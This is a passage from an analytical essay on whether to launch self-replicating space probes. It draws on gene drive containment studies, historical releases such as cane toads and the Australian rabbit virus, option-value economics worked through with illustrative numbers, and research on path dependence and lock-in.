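
where f is the fitness of its carriers relative to wild animals and P is the probability that copying succeeds. If the drive reduces fitness by 10%, P only has to exceed about 11%. In early CRISPR drives, it was typically between 37% and 99%.

Some biologists thought that resistance might contain an escaped gene drive. When a cell repairs the cut made by the drive's enzyme without copying the drive, it usually leaves a mutation that the enzyme can no longer cut. Animals with this mutation eventually outcompete those carrying a drive that reduces fitness. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested this idea by simulating the release of 15 engineered animals into a population of 500. They assumed that the drive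 reduced fitness by 10% and that resistance did not reduce it. At all three copying rates they tried (15%, 50% and 90%), most of the population, on average, ended up irreversibly altered, either by the drive or by resistance mutations it had created.

At a copying rate of 50%, the gene drive peaked at about 35% of the population on average, and releasing ten animals was nearly always enough for it to invade. To keep the average peak below 10%, more than half the population would have had to be resistant beforehand. In a further model of five linked groups of 100 animals, one migrant every two generations virtually guaranteed that the drive would escape to another group.

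The ten-animal figure assumes that each mating adds one adult to the population. For malaria mosquitoes, each mating adds about ten, which raises the figure to about 33 under the model's scaling rule. An accident could still release that many. The model covers only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population might wipe out its hosts before it spread to neighbouring populations.

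These results make a small field trial of a self-sustaining drive hard to justify. In their daisy-chain paper, Noble and colleagues point out that if a trial showed the drive could spread through wild populations, the drive would already be spreading across borders.

### Why a second drive would not restore the original population

In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) suggested that a "reversal" drive could overwrite a harmful one. The simplest version uses the original drive's cutting enzyme, rather than one of its own, to cut that drive out and copy itself into the gap.

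Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, found that releasing a reversal drive often fails to remove the original drive. The original drive converts wild genes, the reversal drive converts the original drive, and wild animals outbreed carriers of the reversal drive because that drive reduces their fitness. The three therefore usually settle into a stable mix. Before they do, the original drive may become so rare that it dies out by chance. This is sometimes more likely after a modest release than after one as large as the existing population, because the larger release can bring the mix almost directly to its stable state.

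*Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* describes a laboratory experiment in which caged mosquito populations with only a gene drive collapsed after six generations. Adding mosquitoes with a protein that blocks the drive's cutting enzyme prevented the collapse, but the drive remained in the population alongside the protein.

An "immunising" reversal drive carries its own enzyme and overwrites both the original drive and the wild gene. In the model by Vella and colleagues, it eliminates both but leaves the enzyme in the population. A third drive could restore the wild sequence, but Esvelt and colleagues recognised that it would still leave cutting machinery behind. If the first drive has already wiped out a species that others depended on, correcting the genes of the survivors won't repair the damage.

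### Field trials and rules

Nobody has yet had to attempt such a reversal in the wild. In November 2026, UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reported that no one had released gene-drive mosquitoes anywhere. Target Malaria, a research consortium developing them, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. According to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, a gene drive that researchers described in December 2025 eliminated caged populations of an important malaria mosquito without producing resistance.

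Governments disagree about what should happen next. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reported that in October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected by a single vote a moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms into the wild. An 88% majority then voted to evaluate each case separately. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reported that a year later, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment for modified organisms.

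### Two releases that nobody recalled

In 1935, the sugar industry brought 101 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to control insect pests. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that people then released thousands of their offspring along the coast. The toads failed to control the pests. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* describes how they came to occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres within eighty years, with their invasion front advancing faster each year. According to *Moving south*, the front now moves more than 50 kilometres a year in the tropics.

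The toads sped up partly because the fastest movers reach the front first and breed with one another there. Early arrivals may also benefit from having more food to themselves. Toads at the front now have differently shaped skeletons and travel in rapid, repeated bounds. *The accelerating anuran* notes that many of their differences from toads in long-settled areas are heritable. The formula for catching a probe assumed a constant speed. If a probe's copies can inherit differences in speed, a pursuer that leaves late may face a faster target as well as a longer chase.

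Nobody has halted the cane toads' advance across the mainland. *Cane Toads on Cowpats* reports that in dry country the toads depend partly on water that people provide. This might give people some control over where the toads can live.

In 1995, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus escaped from quarantine pens on Wardang Island, 4 kilometres off South Australia, where Australian researchers were testing it. According to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014), the virus spread between pens on 23 September and probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. It reached the mainland on about 1 October, but nobody found a confirmed case there until 12 October. By 22 October, and possibly ten days earlier, it was at two sites more than 300 kilometres from the island.

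Overall, the virus spread 2 to 9 kilometres a day, so it could have travelled 20 to 100 kilometres on the mainland before anyone found the first case. Rabbits seldom range more than 600 metres, and flies that fed on the carcasses probably carried the virus between populations. The authorities had prepared a programme called Operation Garter to contain an escape, but it failed, according to *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of a book about the episode.

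Rabbit numbers fell by 60% nationwide, and in 1996 Australia began using the virus officially. The escape had pre-empted the decision the trial was meant to inform. The rabbit population has since partly recovered and developed some resistance, but the virus still causes regular outbreaks. In 1997 someone smuggled it into New Zealand, where farmers reportedly blended infected rabbits and spread the mixture on carrot baits.

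Toads and rabbit viruses show how badly a recall can fail. But they are well known because they spread so far, so they are poor evidence of how often recalls fail.

### From organisms to probes

Whether a released organism can be recalled depends partly on its design. The same kind of cutting enzyme can produce a drive that takes over five populations in a row or one that barely reaches the fourth, depending on how the designers arrange the parts. But the safer designs achieve less. Sterile flies need factories that produce hundreds of millions a week, a threshold drive needs a very large release, and a daisy-chain drive stops spreading a few populations away. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and anyone who wants to eliminate it across a continent has a strong reason to prefer the drive that keeps spreading. A group that wanted to settle a whole galaxy would have a similar reason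 to build probes without such limits.

Probes that cannot copy themselves resemble sterile insects. A threshold gene drive is harder to imitate in space, because it relies on a wild population that outnumbers the few carriers that stray, and a probe arriving at an empty star system would find no such population.

Unlike settlers, toads have no aims, so they cannot deliberately remove a limit on their own breeding. The New Zealand farmers showed that containment is much harder when people want the spread to continue.

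These organisms also remain within human reach. Officials can count screwworm infestations every month, and the United States can build a new fly factory sixty years after its first campaign. If a probe settled a galaxy that no signal from home could reach, its makers could not try again to control it.

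## The value of keeping an option open

If nobody can correct a launch afterwards, it is obviously worth learning more beforehand. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wilderness worked out how much this learning is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development would destroy it permanently. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

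Both papers criticised a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis, replacing each uncertain outcome with its average. When a step is irreversible and more information is on the way, this shortcut overstates the step's value relative to waiting. Planners who use it will take irreversible steps too often, and Henry showed that this holds even for planners who don't mind risk. Economists call this the "irreversibility effect".

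The effect requires an opportunity to learn more, in addition to uncertainty and irreversibility, as the OECD notes in a chapter on cost-benefit analysis.

### Launching now or waiting

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the effect works. Suppose a civilisation can launch self-replicating probes now or wait for a while and then decide. It judges outcomes by its own values, on a scale where staying home is worth 0. A launch that turns out well is worth 100 and has a probability of 0.6. A launch that turns out badly is worth −80 and has a probability of 0.4. Launching now is therefore worth

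0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

Waiting costs 5% of either outcome, so a later launch is worth 95 or −76. If the civilisation learns nothing while it waits, it will launch anyway, because the average is still positive. Waiting is then worth 95% of 28, or 26.6. If it learns exactly how a launch would turn out, it will launch in the good case and stay home in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0 = 57.

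A planner who uses averages compares 28 for launching now with 26.6 for waiting, and launches now. The 28 is correct, but in calculating the 26.6 the planner wrongly assumes that the civilisation would launch even after discovering that the launch would be a disaster. A planner who accounts for learning would compare 28 with 57.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If X is the uncertain value of a later launch, then

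average of max(X, 0) ≥ max(average of X, 0).

The left side is the value of choosing after learning X, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand. Fisher (1997) gives a short proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Someone who knows X can pick the better option in each case, while someone who doesn't has to make one choice for all cases. Knowing X can't make a person worse off, because they can ignore it.

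### Quasi-option value

The quasi-option value in this example is 30.4, the difference between 57 and 26.6. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes it as the value of learning, given that the decision-maker postpones the step. Here it equals the chance of a bad launch multiplied by the loss avoided, or 0.4 × 76.

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their idea from an older "option value", which depended on people's dislike of risk and could be negative. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on attitudes to risk and is never negative.

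Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a notional tax on the irreversible step. A planner who uses averages can still reach the right decision by subtracting 30.4 from the value of launching, which reduces it from 28 to −2.4, below the 26.6 that averages give for waiting. But a planner who has already worked out that waiting is worth 57 shouldn't subtract the tax as well, because that would count the value of learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value results from a properly structured analysis and that nobody can estimate it separately and add it in.

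They disagree with Freeman about whether quasi-option value can be negative. In their view, he confused the value of learning with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome were only 5%. Launching now would be worth 91 and waiting with full learning would be worth 90.25, so the civilisation should launch, even though the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 3.8. With these payoffs and a 5% loss from waiting, launching now is better whenever the chance of a bad outcome is below about 6%.

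**Irreversibility is therefore not a sufficient reason to avoid a step.** Arrow and Fisher made this point in their original paper, where irreversibility reduces the net benefits of a step and the planner then weighs what remains in the usual way.

The advantage of waiting also depends on how much a successful launch is worth. If it were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the quasi-option value would still be 30.4, because learning helps only by preventing a bad launch. But the 5% loss from delay would be much larger. Launching now would be worth 568 and waiting 570, so the large advantage of waiting would almost disappear.

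### The investor's version

Economists who study business investment developed a similar idea separately. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* compares an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm gives up its option when it invests, so it should invest only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the value of the option.

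Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) analyses this example at a 10% interest rate. Building now has an expected profit of 600, so a firm that had to decide now or never would build. If the firm can wait a year and build only if the price rises, its expected profit is 773, so the option to wait is worth 173.

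The quasi-option value in this example is 227, because the firm would make only 545 if it waited without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's measure differs because it compares waiting with the best choice available now, and so deducts the loss from delay. In the space example, their measure is 57 − 28 = 29, while the quasi-option value is 30.4. The gap of 1.4 is what the civilisation loses by launching late without learning.

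Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger explains that this is true only in special cases. Traeger recommends Dixit and Pindyck's measure for deciding whether to wait and quasi-option value for understanding why. Separating learning from delay is useful for the choice about expansion, since people can agree about how much there is to learn but disagree about what would be lost by delaying.

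Both versions also count against giving up on expansion too early. Suppose the chance of a good launch were 0.4. Launching now would be worth −8, so a planner who went by the average outcome and had to choose now or never would never launch. Waiting with full learning would be worth 38, because the civilisation might discover that a launch would go well. Option value therefore supports a temporary halt to expansion but not a permanent ban, which would give up the option to decide later, just as a premature launch would.

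### How much the civilisation has to learn

Nobody could expect to learn exactly how an interstellar expansion would turn out. Suppose instead that waiting produces a forecast, which is correct with probability a whether a launch would go well or badly. If the civilisation follows the forecast, waiting is worth

57a − 30.4(1 − a).

If the forecast is right 80% of the time, this comes to about 39.5, which is still well above 28. But a forecast that is right less than about 65% of the time is useless, because even a warning would not justify cancelling the launch. Waiting for the forecast is better than launching now only if it is right more than about 67% of the time.

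This makes the third premise of the asymmetry argument, that waiting will teach us something relevant, harder to satisfy than it may appear. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that delay can be better only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later, or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. Safer probes, for example, would make the action more beneficial, and might turn the 5% loss from waiting into a gain.

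The post also points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. The example so far has treated a launch as completely irreversible. Suppose instead that the civilisation could launch now, learn how things would turn out, and have a probability s of recalling every probe and copy before they did any damage. Launching now would then be worth 28 + 32s. If recall were certain, this would be 60, which is more than the value of waiting because there would be no delay. But s would have to exceed about 91% for launching to be better than waiting, and the earlier calculations about large fleets suggest that this would be hard to achieve once copying was well under way.

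### Waiting can be irreversible too

Environmental economists soon noticed that delaying a decision can itself have permanent effects. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that a civilisation that waits always keeps its choice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a polluted lake. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can allow it again. If they do nothing, the trout may die out and another species may take their place, so that the trout never return even when the water is clean. Inaction is then the irreversible choice, and the prospect of learning more is a reason to act early. Fisher and Hanemann therefore compare the value of learning after acting with its value after not acting, and the prospect of new information favours whichever choice leaves people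 better able to use it.

Sometimes both choices have permanent effects. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem for pollutants that build up over time, with climate change as an example. A society that expects to learn more might emit less today in case the damage turns out to be irreversible. But it might also hold off on building expensive pollution controls, because it can't recover the money if they turn out to be unnecessary. Theory alone does not determine which of these effects is stronger.

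Expansion into space has the same structure if a central authority has to enforce the wait. The authority may never give up its power, for reasons discussed below under central orders. A second danger is that another group launches before anyone has learned anything.

To include both in the example, let q be the probability that whoever holds the decision entrenches itself for good. Suppose this outcome is worth −40, which is worse than freely staying home but better than a disastrous launch. Let r be the probability that someone else launches uninformed during the wait, which is worth 26.6, the same as a late launch without learning. These are alternatives, so at most one of them happens. If neither does, the civilisation learns everything and gets 57 on average. Waiting is then worth

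57(1 − q − r) − 40q + 26.6r = 57 − 97q − 30.4r.

The table gives the value of waiting for several values of q and r. Launching now is worth 28 throughout.

| Chance of entrenchment (q) | No rival launch (r = 0) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 38.8 |
| 0.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| 0.2 | 37.6 | 28.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.3 | 27.9 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

If there is no risk of a rival launch, waiting is better only if q is below about 0.30. At q = 0.2 and r = 0.3, waiting and launching are almost equally good. Two people who agree about everything else in the example could reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of permanent entrenchment at one in ten and the other at one in three.

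Entrenchment reduces the value of waiting by more than three times as much as a rival launch of the same probability. It replaces an expected gain of 57 with a loss of 40, whereas a rival launch removes only the benefit of learning. If there were no risk of entrenchment and a rival were certain to launch, waiting would be worth 26.6, only 1.4 less than launching now.

This result assumes that the waiting civilisation would value a rival's expansion as much as its own late launch. Rivals who ignored a request to wait might well be more reckless than average. If their launch were worth 0 instead of 26.6, and there were no risk of entrenchment, waiting would be better only if r were below about 0.51. According to the 2015 finance paper, quasi-option value has theoretical difficulties where competitors can act first, because the theory was developed for a single decision-maker who can't be pre-empted.

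The conclusion is also sensitive to how bad a permanent central order would be. With no rival launch, the highest acceptable q is:

- 0.51 if the permanent order is worth 0, the same as staying home
- 0.30 if it is worth −40
- 0.21 if it is worth −80, as bad as a disastrous launch
- 0.06 if it is worth −400

Anyone who thinks a permanent tyranny could be far worse than a failed expansion should therefore worry about even a small chance of tyranny. But the same reasoning applies to the launch, since expansion could also end in something far worse than −80.

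Imperfect information lowers these limits. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, waiting is better only if q is below about 0.14, assuming an entrenched order is worth −40 and nobody else launches. A civilisation that expects to learn little by waiting can't justify taking much political risk to wait.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) treats both dangers as part of the same problem. It recommends keeping options open by delaying widespread space settlement, preventing autocracy, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. It adds that a country or company that seized resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. If so, early expansion within the solar system could also produce an entrenched power, which means q is not only a risk of waiting, and a well-designed delay might reduce it.

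### When the choice is a matter of degree

Arrow and Fisher's result covers all-or-nothing choices and choices of degree in which benefits rise linearly with the level of development. Hanemann points out in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions need to be modified when people can choose any level of development between none and all.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein derived general conditions for such cases, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A decision-maker chooses the size of a first step, receives some evidence, updates the probabilities, and then chooses a second step. Let J be the best expected result from the second stage, given the size of the first step and the updated probabilities. The slope of J is how much it changes when the first step gets slightly larger. If this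 slope is a concave function of the probabilities, meaning that its average over different possible probabilities is no higher than its value at their average, then better evidence calls for a first step that is no larger. If the slope is convex, better evidence calls for a first step that is no smaller. If it is neither, Epstein's conditions do not determine how better evidence affects the first step.

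In his example of a failure, a person divides their wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on further saving before the second period ends. Saving more at the start keeps more options open, because they can't reinvest money they have already spent. But if they strongly prefer even consumption, the prospect of learning leads them to save less at the start. They expect to manage their later savings better, so they can afford to spend some of the gain early. Similarly, a civilisation that wanted every generation to do about equally well might leave fewer options to descendants it expected to choose wisely.

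Climate change is a more practical exception. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions *less* today, the opposite of what many economists had inferred from Arrow, Fisher and Henry. One plausible explanation is that people who expect to know more can adjust their emissions later, so they have less need to cut them now as a precaution.

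*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines when scientific progress justifies earlier prevention. For small risks, progress leads to earlier prevention if people's "prudence" is more than twice as strong as their dislike of risk. Prudence is roughly how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people set something aside.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated these exceptions. They argue that several of the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect can hold when a condition fails. They accept two exceptions, the savings example and a case with an oddly shaped benefit function, but consider both rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a simpler test, under which the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible.

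Narain and colleagues also warn that the smaller step is not always the more flexible one. A firm that can easily replace machines with workers can own few machines and still be free to produce a lot or a little, but a firm that can't may have more freedom with a larger stock of machines. Similarly, a civilisation that postponed expansion by never developing spacecraft would have fewer options than one that built them and kept them at home, although the second would probably have a higher r.

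How much these exceptions matter depends on the kind of expansion. Founding settlements one at a time is a choice of degree, like emitting greenhouse gases. People can found a few, see how they develop, and slow down. Launching self-replicating probes is much closer to an all-or-nothing choice, because even one working probe might eventually settle everything within reach. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's original result therefore applies most directly to the launches that are hardest to recall.

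### When people can learn only by acting

In the original models, information arrives over time whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Freeman, and independently the economists Jon Miller and Frank Lad, pointed out that people can sometimes get the information only by taking at least part of the step. An oil company can't be sure what lies under the seabed until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann accepted in their 1985 paper that such cases strengthen the argument for some early development.

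In the space example, if the civilisation could learn how a launch would turn out only by launching, waiting would be worth only 26.6. It would do better to launch now, which is worth 28.

Fisher and Hanemann reply that the important unknowns in conservation usually concern the value of what people would destroy. Scientists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. Some questions about expansion can likewise be answered without expanding. Engineers can test how accurately a machine copies itself in a sealed facility, and philosophers can discuss what a good interstellar society would be like without founding one. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out what a colony's politics would be like after a thousand years of isolation without letting one exist for that long.

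Even then, it matters how much of the step people must take to learn from it. In Freeman's model, any development, however small, reveals everything. If that were true of space settlement, people could learn everything from a single isolated colony without the means to expand, and the larger choice would stay open. But if they could learn only from a full-scale expansion, the lessons would come too late to help them decide whether to expand.

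A trial can also escape and become the release it was meant to test, as happened with the rabbit virus on Wardang Island. In the example, an escaped trial would have much the same effect as an uninformed launch by a rival, so r should include the probability of escape. If a trial would reveal everything, had a 20% chance of escaping and carried no other risks, it would be worth about 51, still far more than launching at once. The case for a trial is weaker for self-replicating machines whose behaviour people can observe only by letting them spread, because the chance of escape is then close to 100%.

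### Whether later deciders would use what they learn

All the calculations above assume that whoever decides after the wait will act on the evidence and will judge outcomes by the same values as the people who chose to wait. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold over the timescales involved.

This objection comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether the future will be good on balance still want to prevent extinction, because our descendants will know more and can always choose extinction themselves. The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that the people of a terrible future are unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and coordinate on that choice. If they had both, their world would probably not have become so terrible.

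The post quotes several earlier writers, including Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who considered whether to leave the decision about colonising space to future agents. They argued that only relatively good futures contain much option value. To decide better than we could, future agents would need better values and more knowledge than we have, and such agents would probably colonise space fairly well if they did it at all. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than we could now. Lukas Gloor similarly thinks that if careful, open-minded altruists end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

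To see how this affects the example, let m be the probability that the later deciders cancel the launch when they learn that it would go badly. Waiting is then worth

26.6 + 30.4m,

leaving aside entrenchment and rival launches. If m is 0, all the learning is useless. But m has to exceed only about 5% for waiting to be better than launching now, since ignoring a warning leaves the civilisation hardly worse off than if it had launched at the start. The need for good deciders becomes much greater when waiting has other risks. If q is 0.2, m has to exceed about 61%.

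The relevant probability is that of people heeding a warning *in the cases where a launch would go badly*, which may be quite different from the average across all cases. A reckless or cruel government is more likely both to run an expansion badly and to ignore anyone who warns against it. A civilisation that would heed most warnings might therefore ignore warnings about the launches that would go badly.

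The later deciders could also do worse than ignore the evidence. If their values had become the reverse of those of the people who chose to wait, they would launch only when the outcome would be bad by the earlier generation's standards, and waiting would be worth 0.4 × (−76), or −30.4. The rule that information can't make a decision worse fails here because it applies only if the person who learns shares the values of the person who waits. One reply to the post calls this "option disvalue". Another says that the argument works best when the person who keeps the options open also makes the choice, and that even thoughtful people might accept enormous suffering for other goals, or endorse harsh punishment. It compares relying on humanity's later reflection to hoping that machines bent on turning the universe into paperclips will first reflect on what colour the paperclips should be.

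These are good reasons not to assume that time will improve the decision, but weaker reasons to launch now. An immediate launch would also leave the future to later people, who may have equally bad values and would have no common authority left to restrain them. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, makes a similar point about settling space before humanity has reflected together.

Gloor doesn't dismiss option value either. He accepts that our descendants will know more and might discover considerations that change how we think about the worst risks. In another reply to the post, a commenter complains that its title is too broad, since the argument is about preventing extinction and gives little reason against keeping options open in general. A civilisation can also try to raise m while it waits, for example by protecting dissent or by dividing the power to authorise a launch among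 groups that don't trust one another. Otherwise, it may go ahead with a launch even after learning that it would be a mistake.

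## How early events fix later outcomes

Earlier events may already have narrowed the choices of a civilisation that waits before expanding. Social scientists use the term path dependence when a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

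The first few draws largely determine where. If r of the N balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(r/N) × (r + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − r/N) × r/(N + 1) = r/N.

The expected final share of red balls equals the current share, so the current share is always the best forecast. After two red draws, three of the four balls are red, the expected final share is 75%, and red has a 7 in 8 chance of ending up in the majority. The first draw moves the share by almost 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than 0.1.

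In some random processes, early events don't affect the long-run outcome. If the person adds a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, the share returns to 50% whatever happened at the start. Much of the disagreement about the long-run future is about which of the two urns it resembles.

### Technologies that win by getting ahead

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) applied this idea to markets. In its model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B, which both become more useful as more people adopt them. Some people naturally prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs personal taste, and even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A. Every newcomer then adds to A's lead,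 so the market has entered an absorbing state, meaning one it never leaves.

Suppose that half of all people prefer technology A, half prefer technology B, and a lead of ten users is enough to outweigh anyone's taste. If the first three adopters all happen to prefer A, its chance of taking the whole market rises from 50% to 65%. On average, one technology wins after about a hundred adoptions, counting from the first.

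Arthur found that the technology that wins isn't necessarily the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Foresight can make the problem worse, because people adopt whichever technology they expect others to choose.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1860s and 1870s, Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington took over production, but by the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs had no type bars to jam, and some had more sensible layouts.

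Touch typing began in the late 1880s, and early touch typists used Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find at work. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while changing a machine's keyboard was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

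David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised too early on the wrong system, QWERTY, and that "decentralized decision making" had been enough to keep it there. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Typists and employers might all have gained by switching together, but nobody had much reason to go first.

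### Bad outcomes that people could have avoided

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but think other economists draw the wrong conclusion from this. Some of these effects are harmless, and others are regrettable but nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a failure only if someone knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, and they argue that convincing examples of this are lacking.

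Their main reason is that anyone who knows of a better option can usually profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. If people consider only their own immediate gain, they all choose A. But an owner of B can pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to choose it, and recover the money from later users.

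Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of going on sale there in 1977. Buyers preferred VHS mainly because it could record for longer. Its early lead did not protect Betamax from a rival with a real advantage and a determined owner.

The evidence on keyboards is still disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that history shows QWERTY to be a harmful choice. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found, in 2009, no market that stayed with an inferior product. By contrast, Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) tested several claims about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and computer searches, and found strong support for David.

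For a civilisation considering expansion, the distinction between ignorance and poor coordination matters more than the keyboard example itself. People who commit to a bad outcome because nobody could have known better needed more time to learn, whereas people who know better but can't change course together need a way to coordinate. Liebowitz and Margolis give good reasons to think that markets on Earth can often solve the coordination problem without a central authority. Markets would be much less effective at this between star systems, because messages travel so slowly that negotiating a payment could take generations, and there might be no court to enforce the agreement.

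### Evidence from Peru

Economists have also looked for the effects of events that ended centuries ago. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010), an influential study of this kind, examines the mita, a system of forced labour in Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities outside the mita's boundary did not have to send anyone.

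Dell compared districts on either side of this boundary, allowing for gradual changes across the landscape. She used only a stretch in southern Peru where both sides lay at similar elevations and the Spanish had assessed similar taxes on their communities just before the mita began. If the two sides were alike in other respects, a sudden difference at the boundary today would be an effect of the mita.

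She estimated that household consumption was about 25% lower in the former mita districts in 2001, and that stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common. Her explanation involves land ownership. The colonial government discouraged large estates in mita districts because it didn't want to compete with landowners for workers. Elsewhere, landowners with secure property lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal land ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles, and the mita districts suffered land seizures and rebellions.

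Migration may also explain part of the difference in living standards. *Migration as a channel of persistence* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2016) found that mita districts have 47% fewer surnames today. If many people fled the mita, the difference could partly reflect who left and who stayed.

### Kelly's criticism

The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts that such studies can distinguish the effects of history from ordinary geographical patterns. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so data from hundreds of districts may contain much less independent evidence than they seem to. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

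Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate the problem with two invented maps of random values. Nearby places on each map have similar values, but the two maps are unrelated. A standard test that ignores this similarity gives a "significant" relationship between such maps 38% of the time, when it should be about 5%. After Conley and Kelly corrected for geographical trends and the similarity of neighbours, only 2 of 30 published studies had results that were significant at the usual 5% level.

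Dell's was not one of the two. The p-value for her consumption result (the probability of a difference at least this large if the mita had no effect) rose from 0.001 to 0.19. But Conley and Kelly stress that they are not disproving individual studies. An effect may be real even if the data are too weak to confirm it.

Dell had already reported that the consumption result was not significant in her most flexible model of geography. Conley and Kelly retested only that result, which comes from about 1,500 households, not her data on the heights of more than 150,000 children. The height data give somewhat better support, although only one of her four estimates of stunting was significant at the 5% level in the same flexible model.

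Sascha Becker and Hans-Joachim Voth each co-wrote a study that Conley and Kelly re-examined. They have since worked with Boll on software that tests for an extreme form of this geographical similarity and corrects for it (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*).

The evidence that events shape places for centuries is therefore weaker than it looked in 2010. Even if it were stronger, we could infer little from it about the next million years. Researchers have more reason to study old institutions that seem to have had lasting effects than ones that don't, and the causes of change may be very different in future.

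### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

For the very long run, the most careful definition of lock-in comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider some feature of civilisation, such as its form of government. The feature is locked in at a particular time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

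They define "global value lock-in" similarly. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, these actors all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

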